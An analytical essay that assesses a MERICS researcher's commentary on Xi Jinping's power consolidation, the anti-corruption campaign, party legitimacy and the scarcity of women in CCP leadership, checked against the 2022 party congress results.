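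When Xi became general secretary in 2012, Tan said, his coalition consisted of "princelings", leaders from elite families like his own. They held four of the seven seats on the Politburo Standing Committee. She described this as a way to curb the *tuanpai*, a rival coalition of officials who had mostly risen through the Communist Youth League. An anti-corruption campaign then removed Xi's rivals, and in his second term, from 2017, he promoted his closest associates. By the time of the interview, princelings no longer dominated the leadership as they had, and the strongest group appeared to be "the Xi coalition".

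Tan thought the anti-corruption campaign had made Xi look responsive to public anger about elite corruption, somewhat repaired the party's image, and let him "clean house". By late 2021 the campaign was becoming part of the common prosperity policy, because Xi blamed "illegal income" for widening the gap between rich and poor.

These purposes are compatible, since an official can be both corrupt and a rival. Where corruption is widespread, a leader can choose which guilty people to pursue. But Tan named no cases in the interview, so the interview doesn't show how often politics decided who was targeted. MERICS's *Preview* of the 2022 party congress also described the campaign as a means of enforcing loyalty, and said the party could label officials who questioned Xi's zero-Covid policy "anti-establishment". This account matches Tan's, but it comes from her own institute.

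The interviewer made some of the boldest claims in the interview. In one question, the interviewer presented Xi as a possible "compromise candidate" between the Youth League and the Shanghai Gang, the network around the former leader Jiang Zemin. In another, the interviewer placed Xi in the Shanghai Gang and said that most of the purged leaders belonged to it. Tan did not take up the "compromise candidate" idea. On the purges, she said only that they had reached "a coalition he is supposed to be part of".

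### Borrowing from the New Left

The interviewer also suggested that the New Left, a group of intellectuals critical of inequality and crony capitalism, had long been laying the ideological foundation for Xi's programme. Tan agreed that their ideas were visible in his rhetoric but would not call him a follower. She thought he was borrowing the ideas most likely to win popular support and extend his influence in the party.

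In a MERICS paper on ideology in China, Shi-Kupfer, Ohlberg and colleagues (2017) described competing ideas online as a challenge to official orthodoxy. A leader facing such a challenge can gain by adopting his critics' popular themes, whatever he privately believes.

Some of the resemblance may also have a source inside the party, because Xi could have drawn on Wang Huning, its chief ideologist, rather than the New Left. MERICS's *China in 2022*, published in December 2021, profiled Wang and credited him with developing several of Xi's main concepts. Wang had argued since the 1990s that America's liberal capitalism was flawed and that strong party leadership was superior.

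In the same publication, Tan's colleague Jacob Gunter expected only superficial redistribution before the 2022 congress. He thought that Xi, if he was "a true believer", might feel confident enough to go much further afterwards. Instead, Beijing eased its pressure on the technology companies, and Xi had already warned against generous welfare in 2021. This fits Tan's view that Xi borrows ideas selectively better than the view that he is a committed New Leftist, though a weak economy might also have restrained a believer.

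### Mao and the party's legitimacy

Asked why Xi was invoking Mao Zedong's ideas, Tan said the party wants to stay in power but does not gain legitimacy the way parties in liberal democracies do, so it draws on its history. Invoking Mao lets Xi present his own rule as a continuation of Mao's.

China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, gives a different account of the party's legitimacy. It argues that since the end of the Cold War, this legitimacy has rested mainly on economic performance and nationalism, and that Xi stepped up patriotic education as growth slowed. The two accounts overlap, because patriotic education teaches a version of the party's history, but they differ on how much legitimacy that history can provide by itself. If growth is a main source of legitimacy, invoking Mao can at best partly make up for a weak economy.

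Jamestown Foundation's *China in 2022* argues, as Tan had, that the 2021 resolution on history cemented Xi's status as "core" leader. But Xi's stronger position within the party is weak evidence that the public finds the party more legitimate.

A former professor with long experience of the party's inner politics argues in Foreign Affairs that Xi angered insiders by abandoning collective rule and building a personality cult like Mao's. Tan had also expected resistance, telling The Week that Xi's attempt to push China in a new direction through ideology would "get a lot of push-backs".

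### Why so few women lead

Tan's comment of 3 June 2021 begins with Mao's slogan "Women hold up half the sky" and the promise of equal rights in the first constitution under the CCP, then contrasts them with the party's record. The Politburo had one woman, the vice premier Sun Chunlan, and its Standing Committee had none. Two of the 31 provincial governors were women. Citing ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, Tan wrote that women made up less than 9% of party secretaries and heads of local governments. The Central Committee had almost never been more than 10% female.

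That last figure is right. In *Female Representation in the Chinese Leadership Prior to the Party Congress*, Li (2022), a scholar at the Brookings Institution in Washington, found only two exceptions, the committees of 1973 and 1977. Women's share fell from 10% on the committee elected in 2007 to 7.9% on the one elected in 2017. Li quoted the title of Tan's comment as a blunt statement of something few China specialists would dispute.

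According to Li, women made up 28.8% of the party's members in June 2021 and 44.8% of those who had joined in the previous 18 months. Many of these women had joined too recently to have reached the top, but that can explain only part of the gap between women's share of the membership and their share of the leadership. Women were already 16.6% of members in 2002, about twice their share of the 2017 Central Committee.

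Tan blamed the attitudes of the party, which she said expects women to fulfil social and economic functions set by men and sees greater female autonomy as a threat. She wrote that Xi had revived Confucian ideas that put harmony in the household above equality. In 2015 the party restructured the All-China Women's Federation, its organisation for women's interests, to "listen to the party's words and follow the party's lead". In Bloomberg's *Top China Covid Fighter Is Woman Who Hit Party's Glass Ceiling* (2022), Tan said the party had made little or no effort to change a political culture that favours men in promotions.

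Such attitudes surely matter, but *Where are the women in Chinese politics?* (The Strategist, 2023) points out that women entering politics face them in many societies. In Li's figures, women made up 9.5% of the Central Committee of Vietnam's ruling Communist Party, only slightly more than in China's.

CCP career paths provide a more specific explanation. Bloomberg found that in the 1970s and 1980s women had run the central bank and the ministries for chemicals, textiles and foreign economic relations, posts that often led to promotion. More recently, the party has tended to give women posts in education, health and propaganda. Minglu Chen of the University of Sydney, quoted in Milli Chronicle's *Sun's departure will leave a void in the party's upper echelons*, said that top jobs often go to people who have managed state companies, ministries or regional governments, and that the party often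 passes women over for those management roles. Harriet Evans, in Positions Politics, traces the problem to the local level, where the system has given women little encouragement to become politically active.

This fits Tan's explanation well enough. If senior men think women are suited to caring work, they will give them the health portfolio, which seldom leads to the Standing Committee. Of the almost 42,000 medical staff who worked on the Covid outbreak in Wuhan, two in three were women, according to ChinaFile's *Pretty Lady Cadres*, and officials publicised their sacrifices. Sun spent almost 100 days in the city directing the response. Unlike Zhang Gaoli, who had held the same post in Tianjin before her, she never reached the Standing Committee.

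### Birth policy as a tool of the state

Tan's comment appeared just after China had raised the limit for married couples from two children to three. The introduction on the MERICS website describes women's reproductive rights as "tools of the state", and Tan argues in the comment that the party was using them to avert a population crisis. Births had fallen for four years in a row, and nearly a fifth of the population was over 60. After restricting most couples to one child for more than three decades, the party wanted a baby boom.

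Tan wrote that the party was trying to raise the birth rate through persuasion and restrictions when it should have been helping women combine work and family. Officials urged women to embrace their "unique physical and mental traits" for bearing and nursing children. Since 2015 state television had broadcast an annual competition, "The Most Beautiful Family", that celebrated devoted mothers and housewives. Some provinces had made abortions harder to get, and couples who wanted a divorce now had to wait 30 days.

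The restrictions are harder to interpret than the propaganda. Authorities said the abortion rules were meant to stop parents from aborting girls, a common practice under the one-child policy. Tan responded by citing the national health commission, which said in 2018 that most abortions followed unplanned pregnancies in young single women. The rules could therefore affect many women who were not choosing a child's sex, but this doesn't prove that officials wanted more births. Tan gave no provinces or dates for the rules, so readers can't check whether they followed the fall in births. The divorce rule concerns marriage more than reproduction.

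Tan's argument still holds under the three-child policy because the state kept the power to set the number, even though couples had more freedom than under the previous limit. Radio Free Asia's *Why do so few women hold high office* quotes a critic who takes the same view, that limiting births and encouraging them both violate women's reproductive rights.

Tan argued that these policies stemmed from the lack of women in top posts. In October 2022 she told France 24, in the interview that Milli Chronicle apparently reposted, that women's under-representation was "one of the root causes" of China's demographic crisis. She said the government was giving families money without considering why women did not want more children. In *For China's women, this week's Congress is unlikely to mean progress*, a Reuters story carried by Inquirer, she also linked the shortage of women leaders to the gender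 pay gap and domestic abuse.

More women in power would plausibly have produced better family policy. The claim about the root causes of low births is much weaker, because births have also fallen in the Nordic countries, where women hold far more political power. Sun's career doesn't settle the matter, because she was one woman among 25 Politburo members and her main task in her last years there was to enforce Xi's Covid policy.

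### The 2022 congress

The congress of October 2022 gave Xi a third term as general secretary. Tan had said ten months earlier that he had "cemented the pathway" to one. This was a safe prediction, since China had removed the term limit for its presidency in 2018 and her MERICS colleagues also expected him to stay.

Her description of a dominant Xi coalition was a better test of her analysis, and the new line-up supported it. Legarda (2022), in *China Security and Risk Tracker 04/2022*, wrote that Xi had "stacked" the Politburo and its Standing Committee with loyalists. RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, concluded in *The Future of Factional Politics in China under Xi Jinping* that the old balance between groups such as the Shanghai Gang and the Youth League had gone. The Council on Geostrategy's *The 20th Party Congress* recognised only one remaining faction, Xi's own.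 Any resentment among insiders did not stop him from choosing his team.

More surprisingly, the party named 24 men to the Politburo, the first without a woman since 1997, according to Axios' *No women named to China's powerful Politburo for first time* (2022). Sun was 72, past the usual retirement age of 68, and most forecasters had expected another woman to succeed her. They included MERICS and Kim, in *Another Female Leader Emerges?*, a report written during the congress. Li thought the most likely successor was Shen Yiqin, the party secretary of Guizhou province, whose name he spelled Chen Yiqin.

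Tan had been more careful. She told France 24 before the result that "nothing obliges the CCP to replace Sun Chunlan with another woman". She was right, but this was a statement about the rules and not quite a forecast. MERICS's preview made the same point about the rules and still expected a woman. (These interviews also show that Tan was still at MERICS in October 2022.)

This result connects her work on power in the party with her work on women in it. Milli Chronicle quoted Bo Zhiyue, a specialist in Chinese elite politics, as saying that promotion depended entirely on factional ties. Women often have less access to the few men who can promote them, and in 2022 the most important of those men was Xi. In The Millennial Source's *For the first time in 25 years, there are no women* (2022), Lynette Ong of the University of Toronto said Xi was far more interested in filling the Politburo with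 protégés and supporters than in female representation.

At lower levels, the number of women hardly changed. Yu (2022), in *Beijing briefing*, counted 33 women among the 376 full and alternate members of the new Central Committee, three more than in the previous one. Among the full members, who can vote, the number of women rose from 10 to 11, according to Li's figures and Asia Society's *Xi Jinping Shows His Strength By Muscling Women Away From Power* (2022). The provinces lost their only female party secretary, and by December 2023 all 31 provincial party secretaries were men, according to *Women in China's Leadership* (2023) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

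| Women in | Before the 2022 congress | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo Standing Committee | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Politburo | 1 of 25 | 0 of 24 |
| Central Committee, including alternates | 30 of 376 | 33 of 376 |
| Provincial party secretaries | 1 of 31 | 0 of 31 (December 2023) |

There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. Provincial officials change too often for the 2023 figure to be reliable now, but the party normally selects a new Politburo only at a congress, and the next one is due in 2027.
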